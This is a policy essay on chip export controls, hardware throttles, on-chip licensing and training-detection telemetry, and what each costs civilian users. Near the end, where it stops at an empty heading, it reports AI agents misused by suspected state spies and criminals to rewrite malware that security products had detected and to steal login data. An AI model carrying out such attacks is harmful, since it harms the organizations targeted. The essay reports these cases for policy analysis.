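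This history doesn't show how many weapons programs the controls delayed. Few Western supercomputers seem to have reached hostile countries covertly during the Cold War, so the controls probably kept the machines out. But nobody knows what Soviet engineers would have built with them. The Stanford study's main author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect information on how other countries used fast computers for military work.

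### The Power Mac G4

In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, boasted that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations" because the US government classed it as a supercomputer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine while the narrator called computers with Intel Pentium processors harmless.

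Jobs was exaggerating. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) allowed civilians in those 50 or so countries to receive computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a license. Above 2,000 MTOPS, the seller had to notify the government first, and the sale needed a license only if an agency objected within ten days. Tom's Hardware cites a top speed of 3.2 billion operations per second for the slowest G4, or very roughly 3,200 MTOPS, so a civilian could buy one after this notice period unless an agency objected. Military buyers did need a license.

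On July 26, 1999, before the G4 came out, President Clinton told Congress that the limit would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS because computers up to that speed were too widespread to control. An earlier statement on the website of the export agency, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, had predicted that single chips would pass 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. But a 1997 law made the government wait 180 days before it could apply the new limit. TechJunkie estimates that the G4 was over the old limit for about four months.

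Officials knew the rule was out of date, but it still applied to a home computer because the procedure for changing it couldn't keep up with the industry. The harm was small, since the rule covered only exports and lasted a few months. A similar delay in updating a domestic cap could stop a new computer from being sold to anyone in the country. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the limit rise automatically with the market, but the cap would then not stop civilian computers from becoming more powerful.

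### The PlayStation 2

Japan's trade ministry put Sony's PlayStation 2 games console under export controls almost immediately after it went on sale there in March 2000. Hong, a game industry journalist, reported that the ministry first objected to the console's encryption. In April, the ministry added a concern that people could adapt the parts for weapons, because the console processed detailed images very quickly, as camera-guided missiles do.

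Japan required a license to take more than $472 worth of controlled goods out of the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveler could take one without a license but needed a license for two. The maximum penalty for breaking the rule was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

Within days, the ministry relaxed the strict controls by reclassifying the console as a general-purpose product and simplifying the procedure. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) adds that Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and that the company dismissed the controls as extra paperwork.

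The concern had some basis. In 2010 the US Air Force linked about 1,700 of the next model, the PlayStation 3, into a supercomputer that processed radar images. But Sony had shipped 1.4 million PlayStation 2s in the first month to households that could resell them. By the standard of Goodman and colleagues, officials had lost control of the console while they were still debating it. The license for bulk shipments made more sense than a limit on the console itself, because a military buyer would want hundreds of consoles, far more than a family would.

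### Chips for data centers and chips for games

In October 2022, the US reintroduced export limits based on speed, this time for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop China from using them for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, but said it did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". The rules covered only chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

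The second condition kept gaming cards outside the rules. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, had a TPP of about 5,285 but could exchange only about 64 gigabytes per second with the rest of a computer, too little to meet that condition. Officials dropped the condition in October 2023, after Nvidia used it to keep selling data-center chips to China. That change alone would have extended the rules to the best gaming cards.

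Officials therefore added a test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers. They consider how the maker advertises the chip and whether it has features that only a data center needs, such as a fast connection socket. According to CSET, officials probably also wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, which by itself would have covered many gaming chips. The new test exempts those gaming chips, while older data-center chips are exempt under the performance density criterion.

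| TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centers | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full license | lighter procedure |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | full license | no control |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lighter procedure | no control |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | lighter procedure | no control |

The lighter procedure is a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller must apply at least 25 days before shipping to China, Russia or any other country under a US arms embargo. A PlayStation 5 Pro has a TPP of about 2,400 but isn't a data-center product, so these controls don't cover it.

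This approach is weak because a chip can do the same work whatever its maker calls it. Nvidia's L40S, a data-center card, uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090, yet it needs a full license for China while the gaming card qualifies for the lighter procedure. The L40S does have twice the memory and a shape that fits into servers, but Chinese workshops get around these differences by rebuilding gaming cards for AI work.

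The distinction between gaming cards and data-center chips is easier to defend on the grounds that sales of gaming cards are harder to control. Data-center chips go mostly to a limited number of large buyers, so an exporter has some chance of checking on them. It has almost no chance of checking on the huge numbers of anonymous customers who buy gaming cards in shops.

### The RTX 4090

Even the lighter procedure kept the RTX 4090 out of normal trade with China. It applied from November 2023, and the government had not said how it would decide on the applications. Nvidia didn't wait to find out. In December 2023 it launched the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with 14,592 processing cores switched on instead of 16,384. At the same clock speed, the new TPP is

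5,285 × 14,592 / 16,384 ≈ 4,707

which is about 2% under the limit.

Chinese gamers lost very little performance. Nvidia said the card was about 5% slower in games and creative software, and early Chinese reviews found a similar drop in games. The loss is smaller than the 11% cut in cores because game performance also depends on memory, which Nvidia left unchanged. The official price in China stayed at 12,999 yuan (about $1,800).

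The protection was just as small. For one person running an AI model, speed depends mainly on memory, so the 4090 D generates text almost as fast as the original. It was about 10% slower in tests of AI arithmetic, but a company could make up for that by buying ten cards instead of nine. When a limit falls just below an existing product, the maker will normally reduce the product's performance to meet it, so both the civilian loss and the security gain are small.

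Nvidia's next card for China came closer to separating the two uses. The RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, had all the graphics cores of the normal RTX 5090 and ran games at nearly full speed, but it did AI arithmetic about 29% more slowly, which brought its TPP to roughly 4,750. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with a version that had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth, reportedly to meet a new US limit. The change limits the AI that an individual user can run, but it also affects games and 3D graphics with very detailed scenes.

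### Server processors cross the line

Officials expected difficulty with gaming cards, but probably not with general-purpose processors. In 2024 CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need at least the expedited license for China. Four other processors, three from the small American company Tachyum and one from Tesla, might need a full license. General-purpose processors run websites, databases and company accounts. CSET thinks officials probably never meant to cover them, because the rules list several types of AI chip but not general-purpose processors.

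Intel's processors exceeded the threshold because the company had added circuits for multiplying the large tables of numbers that AI uses. These circuits let a server run a finished AI model without sending the data to a separate chip, which saves time and makes programming easier. Alibaba's cloud business was advertising Intel's Xeon processors for that purpose, and the South Korean company Naver was moving some AI work to them from Nvidia's GPUs.

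If these processors were exempted, China could use them to run AI models and save its scarce AI chips for training. Continuing to control them could push ordinary Chinese customers toward Chinese processors and away from companies such as Intel, which got 27% of its 2023 revenue from China. CSET expected Intel and its competitors to respond as Nvidia had, by switching off the AI circuits in versions for China. Users who only wanted a database would then lose nothing, but a hospital that ran a small diagnostic model on its server would have to run it more slowly or buy another chip.

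A whole class of ordinary computers can therefore come under a fixed limit because chipmakers add AI circuits. The Power Mac G4 also came under a fixed limit as technology advanced, but because of its general speed rather than a single added function, as with the Xeon.

### Exempting small orders

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate the quantity of advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing of these chips to most of the world and covered the parameters of the most advanced AI models that companies keep private. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions. Most other countries each got a national allowance of computing power equal to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, though trusted companies had ways to obtain more.

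The rule protected civilian users by exempting small orders. A buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and those chips didn't count toward the national allowance. The White House said the exemption covered the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The exemption was generous compared with the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, which would start supervision at 16 H100s, about a hundredth as many.

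Nvidia objected that the rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs. Cloud companies and several governments excluded from the allied group also complained. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Nobody therefore knows whether the exemption would have worked, or how many smugglers would have split large orders into small ones. An exemption by quantity fits civilian needs better than a speed limit, because a laboratory can buy the best chips as long as it doesn't need thousands. But it works only if officials can detect when one buyer places orders under several names.

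### Putting American buyers first

A January 2026 rule relaxed the limits for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had by default refused licenses for advanced data-center chips, but it now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,830 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while the newer B200 exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

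Much of the rule protects civilian users in the United States. A seller has to certify that American customers can get enough of the chip and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from them. For each chip model, it may send China at most half the computing power it sells to Americans. If American customers buy 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers may buy up to 50,000. Earlier computer controls were based only on whether the buyer was dangerous, while this one treats chips as a scarce supply that civilians and foreign buyers compete for.

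For Chinese buyers, the rule relies on screening and testing. The customer must have procedures to keep out forbidden users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. The charge of incoherence has some merit. In April 2025 the government required licenses even for the H20, but nine months later it was prepared to license a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP. China's own chips had not improved nearly that much over that period, so a change in the lower bound can't explain the decision.

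Enforcement depends on sellers knowing how a Chinese cloud company's customers use the chips, a harder judgment than the one exporters struggled with in the 1990s. Volume is easier to check, because Nvidia knows how many chips it sells in each country, but a limit on volume doesn't stop a small, capable military laboratory from getting the few hundred chips it needs.

A separate American tariff from the same month adds 25% to the price of certain advanced chips but spares civilian users by exempting chips imported for American data centers, start-ups, consumer products and civilian industry. Officials can tolerate mistakes in applying these exemptions because the government loses only revenue when someone wrongly claims one.

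### Rented chips and bills in Congress

Export rules had always left a gap for companies that rent computing power abroad. CSET noted in 2023 that Chinese companies could still use advanced chips through foreign and American cloud services. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). The word "significant" spares small customers, so a data center with a few Chinese clients among many should be able to keep serving them. But an owner who isn't sure where the line is may turn away a Chinese game studio or research hospital to be safe. American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers for similar reasons after earlier export bans.

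Congress has considered going further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give officials clear authority over rented chips. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it as part of a defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Representative Moolenaar's bill would tie the limit to what China can make for itself, which is close to Goodman and colleagues' lower bound. The bill has no equivalent of their upper bound, so it would control every chip better than China's own, including chips that no one needs for anything dangerous.

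The Chip Security Act matters most for consumers because it would put a location check into the hardware. Senator Tom Cotton's version, introduced in May 2025, defined the chips by their categories in the export rules and had no general exemption for consumer products, so it could cover gaming cards as fast as the RTX 4090. The check would be compulsory only for exports, but Nvidia designs its cards for the whole world and might find it cheaper to put the check into all of them, including those sold to American gamers. Lawmakers could avoid this by using the "designed or marketed" test, but they would then lose track of the gaming cards that Chinese workshops convert. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill, according to "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (The Washington Sun, December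 2026).

### Chinese and European rules

China also controls exports of dual-use goods, but relies more on the buyer's identity and purpose. Its drone rules are the closest comparison with gaming cards. In 2023 China began to require licenses for some high-performance civilian drones, including certain consumer models. A year later it lifted the temporary controls on those consumer models but forbade exporters to send any civilian drone abroad if they know the buyer wants it for military purposes. In practice, both sides in the Ukraine war have used large numbers of Chinese drones and parts, which suggests that a rule about purpose can do little once a product is on sale everywhere.

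China's 2020 encryption law exempts mass-market products from import licenses and export controls on encryption. In October 2025, China extended its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, but exempted exports for medical emergencies and disaster relief. It planned to judge sales for advanced chip production case by case. China suspended those rules a month later in a truce with the United States. Case-by-case licensing lets officials make room for a civilian need that nobody foresaw, but it also lets them hold up a civilian shipment to put pressure on another government.

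The European Union puts more of its exemptions into its list of controlled goods, so buyers can check in advance whether a product is exempt. Encryption products that anyone can buy in a shop and install without much help are mostly exempt. A fast computer inside another product falls under the rules for that product if the product needs it to work and the computer makes up no more than 35% of the product's value. A CT scanner whose computer meets these conditions is treated as a scanner. Member states can still require a license for an unlisted product if it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

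The European list also shows how a measure can go out of date. Its main entry for computers uses a formula that Western countries and others agreed on in 2005 to replace MTOPS, and the formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The limit in recent versions is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A server with eight H100s exceeds it, but a server with eight Blackwell Ultras, which are far better at AI, reaches only about 10 trillion. A 2025 update added some other advanced computing chips, but the old entry still restricts engineers who simulate car crashes more than people who train AI models.

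## Engineering attempts to limit harmful uses and spare the rest

Governments have mostly restricted who may buy a given chip. Engineers have tried to change the chip itself, so that it does dangerous AI work badly and everything else well. Nobody has found a way for a chip to detect which AI work is dangerous, so in practice these designs slow AI in general, or only the largest AI projects.

### Where AI differs from other work

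Games, simulations and AI models rely on the same basic arithmetic, but they differ in the length of the numbers they use, how much data they read and how much their chips need to exchange.

| Job | Length of numbers | What usually limits speed | Data exchanged between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large AI model | 8 or 16 bits | arithmetic and links | a great deal |
| AI reading a long question | 4 to 16 bits | arithmetic | little |
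| AI writing an answer | 4 to 16 bits | memory | little |
| Drawing a game | mostly 32 bits | varies by scene | none |
| Simulating a protein | mostly 32 bits | arithmetic and short delays | little |
| Simulating airflow | often 64 bits | memory | a lot on large machines |

A designer could remove a chip's AI circuits, which calculate with short numbers, but an AI model can also run on the 32-bit arithmetic that graphics needs. Without those circuits, an RTX 5090 would still do 104.8 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of an H100's 16-bit rate. A single user running a finished model would hardly notice the change, because reading the model from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, the card needs about 17 milliseconds per token to read the parameters and less than one millisecond to do the 32-bit arithmetic. The change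 would be noticeable in recent games, which rely on the AI circuits.

Slower memory would affect the AI user more. An H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A job that does fewer operations per byte has to wait for memory, and a language model generating text for one user does only about one operation per byte. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study that models text generation on many kinds of chip, finds that the arithmetic units are at most 1% busy when a chip serves few users. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) reports that memory is also the bottleneck on personal devices.

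But airflow and weather simulations also often do less than one operation per byte, so a cap on memory bandwidth would slow them about as much as it slowed the chatbot.

### Designing a chip around the rules

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), Princeton engineers Ning and Wentzlaff looked for the best AI chips that a company could design within the American limits on total processing performance (TPP), link speed and performance density. Their optimized designs processed questions 4% faster and generated answers 27% faster than a chip that the rules restrict. A company could therefore comply with the limits and still design a better chip for running finished models.

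Nvidia's H20, for example, has a much lower total processing performance (TPP) than the H100, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. If memory is the only bottleneck, the H20 should write text about 19% faster for a single user.

In 2024 the US government extended its controls to memory, using bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). High-bandwidth memory distinguishes AI chips from gaming cards fairly well, since current gaming cards use a cheaper kind. Chip factories have to check incoming designs for this memory and for more than 50 billion transistors. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that general-purpose processors rarely have such memory, so the check is much less useful for them. The transistor count doesn't separate gaming cards from AI chips, because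 an RTX 5090 has about 92 billion. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would spare gamers but restrict engineers who simulate airflow on data-center chips.

Ning and Wentzlaff think regulators could go further and replace the current "designed or marketed" test with a description of a gaming chip's internal design, written so that any chip built to it would be poor at AI. Chips with the same TPP can run a language model at very different speeds. When they combined performance limits with limits on design features, the spread in speed shrank by a factor of up to 42. With a smaller spread, a regulator would restrict fewer harmless chips and miss fewer chips that are good at AI.

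These calculations are for possible chips, and they show more about the effect on AI than on games. The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia sold in China, kept its gaming performance, but its 29% loss of AI speed only slightly hinders someone who can wait.

### A throttle inside the chip

Wentzlaff also worked on a second Princeton study, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), which tests a chip that runs everything at full speed until an authority triggers a throttle. The researchers used a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020. They reduced one part of the chip at a time, in steps down to an eighth of normal, or made its delays up to eight times as long. After each change, they measured how fast the chip did the main calculations an AI model uses to read a question and write an answer.

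Most of their throttles act on two small, fast stores of data. All the chip's cores share the L2 cache, which holds recently used data. Each core also has its own working space, which engineers confusingly call shared memory.

| Change to the simulated chip | Speed lost when reading a question | Speed lost when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
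| L2 output rate cut to an eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |
| Main memory bandwidth cut to an eighth | 34% | 51% |
| Clock of the on-chip network cut to an eighth | 87% | 59% |

A small cache slows a model when it reads a long question, because the model uses the same data many times and the chip has to keep fetching it from main memory. Longer memory delays hardly affect this stage, because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits, but they slow the model when it writes an answer and the chip has little else to do. A throttle for a chatbot service would therefore need at least two controls, because the chips do both jobs.

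Ma and Forzani then tried their four preferred controls, the first four in the table, on six ordinary programs from Nvidia's collection of samples, covering scientific computing, graphics and file conversion. Most slowed down far less than the AI did. The exception was a simulation that repeatedly updates each point in a grid from its neighbors, which also lost a lot of speed when access to shared memory was cut. The losses appear as curves on a chart, without percentages, so a regulator could not use them to estimate what a particular laboratory would lose.

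Switching off cores slowed nearly everything a chip did. That helps explain why Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, which had fewer active cores than the standard RTX 4090, was slower at both games and AI arithmetic.

The controls would add little hardware. Each needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, on a chip with 54 billion transistors. The slowest control takes about 80,000 clock cycles to reach full effect. Ma and Forzani put this at about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is under 60 microseconds.

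The results on AI are fairly solid for a simulation, because calculations for three language models showed the same pattern. The evidence that other users would be spared is much weaker. It comes from six sample programs run with default settings, which can't represent a weather model or a hospital scanner, and none of the six was a real game. The tests also didn't cover AI training.

A bigger gap is that the study compares language models with programs that contain no AI, while much civilian work now uses other kinds of AI. Protein prediction, AI weather forecasts and noise removal in CT scans all rely on large matrix multiplications, the kind of calculation the throttle slows. A chip can't distinguish a matrix used for a medical scan from one used in a cyberattack. Ma and Forzani leave the decision about when to throttle to some other system, which would have to judge the danger correctly.

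However, civilians lose almost nothing until someone triggers the throttle, whereas they lose something every day under a permanent cap. The throttle is also better suited to an emergency than to permanent use. An 80% loss of speed makes a job take five times as long, which could give investigators time to act. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. At that rate, better software would make up for a fivefold slowdown in about a year.

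### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold millions of graphics cards with a limiter that slows only one kind of use. In February 2021, during the graphics-card shortage, it announced that the RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia wanted more of the cards to reach gamers, and it offered miners a separate line of processors with no video output. From May 2021 it also put the limiter into new versions of its faster cards.

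Reviewers found no loss of speed in games, which made this about as clean an attempt to separate two uses of the same chip as anyone could ask for.

Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, however, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that switched the limiter off. On the later cards, mining programs recovered about 70% of full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. The limiter had worked as intended there for about three months and partly for about a year. It did not end the shortage, partly because mining at half speed could still be profitable.

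Mining should have been easier to limit than AI, because Ethereum mining was a single published calculation that a card repeated, while AI developers change their models and programs all the time. But Nvidia's limiter relied partly on software that people could replace, whereas the Princeton throttle would be built into the silicon, with no controls that ordinary software could reach. The mining case is therefore good evidence against software limits but weaker evidence against hardware limits, which nobody has tested against customers who badly want to remove them.

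A failed limiter also did little damage in 2021, because gamers only had to wait longer for a graphics card. A limit meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to be far more reliable.

### Slow links outside a fixed group

Limits on the links between chips are meant to stop large training runs without affecting people who use only a few chips. Nvidia's H800 for China had slower links than the H100, but it also had much slower 64-bit arithmetic, at about 1 trillion operations per second instead of 67 trillion. DeepSeek could still train a leading AI model on H800s, but the chip was nearly useless for engineering work that needs 64-bit arithmetic, such as simulating car crashes. A limit designed to spare science would not have slowed the 64-bit arithmetic.

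Sastry and colleagues discuss a stricter version that allows fast links only between chips in an authorized group. These chips could hold matching cryptographic keys and encrypt the data on their fast links, so that an outside chip couldn't join. O'Gara and colleagues note that the encryption could also help protect a company's AI model from theft, which would give some owners a reason to want it.

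Suppose each group has eight chips, and each chip can send 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, compared with 50 on a typical data-center network. When several groups train a 70-billion-parameter model together, each group has to share about 140 gigabytes of adjustments at every step. That takes about a third of a second on the typical network and 18 seconds on the slow one. A chatbot running inside one group would still work well, because it sends its users only a few bytes per word.

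Large simulations would have the same problem as training. If each chip handles a block of air 500 cells wide in every direction, with five 64-bit values per cell, an H100 needs about 3 milliseconds to read and write all the values once. A group's eight blocks form a larger cube, so three sides of each block face chips in other groups, and the values along those sides come to 30 megabytes. The normal network can send them in 0.6 milliseconds, while the chip is still calculating. The slow network would take 30 milliseconds, so the simulation would run about ten times slower.

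The scientists who would lose most are therefore those whose problems are too big for one group of chips, such as climate modelers, astrophysicists and engineers who simulate turbulence around a whole aircraft. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, links more than 37,000 GPUs for work like this. A laboratory that simulates one protein per GPU or a film studio that renders each frame separately would lose nothing.

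AI developers may also find it easier to adapt than scientists do. They can let groups of chips work on their own for longer before sharing results, though this lowers quality somewhat. Scientists have much less room to do that in an airflow simulation, because the air in each cell pushes on its neighbors at every step. If training methods improve in this direction, a limit on links could hurt the largest simulations more than it hurts AI.

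A regulator could avoid much of the damage by authorizing larger groups of chips for known research centers. It would then need a way to give some chips permissions that others don't have.

### Chips that need a license

On-chip licensing is one way to do that. It is also meant to help with a weakness of export controls, which rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and spot chips that dealers divert through other countries. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

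CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. A typical licensing system would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a protected key, which the owner can't change.
2. The owner applies to the manufacturer or a regulator for a license and supplies whatever evidence the rules require, such as proof that the chip is still in the permitted country.
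3. The issuer creates a digital license for that chip alone, with an expiry date or a maximum amount of computing, and signs it cryptographically.
4. The owner loads the license. The security module checks the signature and makes sure that the chip's built-in software is genuine and up to date.
5. The chip works until the license runs out, and then it stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

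The owner can carry the license to the chip as a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. It needs a reliable clock or meter, and a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can reuse an expired license. Apple already uses similar technology to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

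A license limits who may use a chip but doesn't make the chip less capable of dangerous work. Unless the license sets further conditions, the holder can run anything on the chip.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers could exploit any off switch built into a chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip whose keys the US government could obtain. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could get around the government's access, and the project failed.

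CNAS replies that licensing needs no back door, because the issuer never gets access to the owner's data. The security module could also improve security by requiring owners to install fixes for known flaws. This addresses the fear of spying well, but not the fear of losing the use of the chip. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's computers.

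Ordinary mistakes could also disable chips. If ten million chips each needed a new license every month and one renewal in 10,000 failed, 1,000 chips would stop working each month without any attack. Longer licenses and a grace period would reduce that number, but they would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer.

CNAS accepts that today's commercial security features can't withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. Until they can, it suggests using chips that visibly show when someone has tampered with them, and inspecting them occasionally. That could work for a few hundred data centers, but it would hardly work for gaming cards in people's homes.

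**Surveillance.** In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra expects governments to extend any such system beyond its first purpose. Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police forces may introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. CNAS answers that an owner could prove a specific fact, such as the amount of computing in a training run, without revealing the data or the program. The technology can probably make this possible, but only the law could stop a later government from demanding proof of more things as a condition of renewal.

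Vipra also worries that chip companies would gain control over what their customers do. O'Gara and colleagues list similar control as an advantage, since Nvidia could use these mechanisms to enforce its terms of service and keep gaming cards out of large AI projects. If Nvidia could restrict each kind of chip to its intended customers, some academic laboratories that run protein simulations on gaming cards might have to pay data-center prices.

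**Loss of foreign trust.** Foreign buyers would have to trust that the United States was not keeping secret controls for itself, and Vipra argues that they would have no way to check. There is some evidence for this concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. Chinese officials also had other reasons to favor Chinese chips, so it's hard to say how much the proposals turned them against the H20.

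Supporters think licensing could lead to more foreign sales. If officials were confident that a smuggled chip would stop working, they would have less reason to restrict sales to countries that smugglers pass through. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before they relaxed the rules. Foreign users could easily end up subject to both licensing and export controls.

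### False alarms

Enforcing a license with conditions on use would require a way to recognize AI training without reading the owner's data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that, on ordinary workloads, detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs.

Those figures sound excellent, but the number of false alarms depends on how common training is. Suppose that a computing center runs 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is AI training. The software would flag

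100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 training jobs

99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057 other jobs

That is about 31 false alarms for each actual training job, so only about 3% of flagged jobs would be training.

| Share of jobs that are training | Training jobs flagged per 100,000 | Other jobs flagged per 100,000 | Innocent jobs flagged for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,057 | 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 989 | 3,029 | 3 |
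| 1 in 10 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 0.3 |

A laboratory test can easily hide this problem, because researchers need plenty of examples of both AI training and other work. Nearly half of the ordinary runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection were AI training, a far higher share than a university computing center or a film studio would have. If training were one job in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1% to flag only one innocent job for each training job caught.

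What happens after a flag matters as much as the number of flags. If a flag only leads to a question from the computing center's staff, 3,057 flags would be a nuisance. If it automatically slows the chip, the same error rate would interrupt about one in every 33 innocent jobs, including urgent forecasts and medical scans.

A regulator could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only jobs that use thousands of AI chips, because training is much more common among jobs of that size. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from such controls, mainly to protect privacy and limit other side effects. This exclusion would also spare most scientists from false alarms, though not the few whose simulations fill an entire supercomputer.

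## How much malicious AI use a chip limit would prevent

No chip can yet detect malicious users, so a cap prevents only attacks that need more computing power than the cap allows. How much computing power an attacker needs depends on how they get the AI. Some attackers use a model that a company hosts in data centers and offers through a website or a paid connection. Others download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. A few organizations can train a new model. Most caps affect only one or two of these routes.

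| Type of cap | Using a hosted model | Running an open-weight model | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limit on data-center chips | almost no effect | hampers the largest models in restricted countries | strong effect in restricted countries |
| Limit on large linked groups | no effect on existing models | almost no effect | strong effect |
| Ownership limit of about eight H100s | no effect | hampers only the largest models | strong effect |
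| Speed limit on gaming cards | no effect | somewhat slower | makes a stockpile of gaming cards less useful |
| Limit on memory size or bandwidth | higher prices for everyone | smaller or slower models | some effect |
| Halt to making AI chips | higher prices over time | no effect on machines already sold | stops growth |

The table assumes that companies can keep offering their current models. A rollback severe enough to close AI data centers would end most hosted AI for attackers and everyone else.

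### Misuse of hosted models

Companies can see what people do with hosted models, so most documented misuse involves them. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected Russian state spies targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

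The attackers needed little hardware of their own. One criminal rented ten cloud servers to search for leaked passwords. Others stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. The demanding calculations ran in the data centers that serve Claude, so a limit on the chips people may own would probably not have stopped any of these attacks. A freeze would not have stopped them either, because the attackers used models that were already on sale and were not Anthropic's strongest.

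In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the attacker's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the possible damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they knew a lot about, so the figures don't show how common such misuse is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

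Influence campaigns need even less computing. In spring 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media and to decide when each should comment or share. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists more influence campaigns among the 2026 cases. A model running on a single gaming card can easily write short posts, so people who run such campaigns could do it without a hosted service.

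For biological weapons, the public evidence comes mostly from tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers models released up to October 2025. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one, and in mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones in either test. But in both tests the AI gave written advice, which people can get without owning a powerful chip.

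### Running a downloaded model

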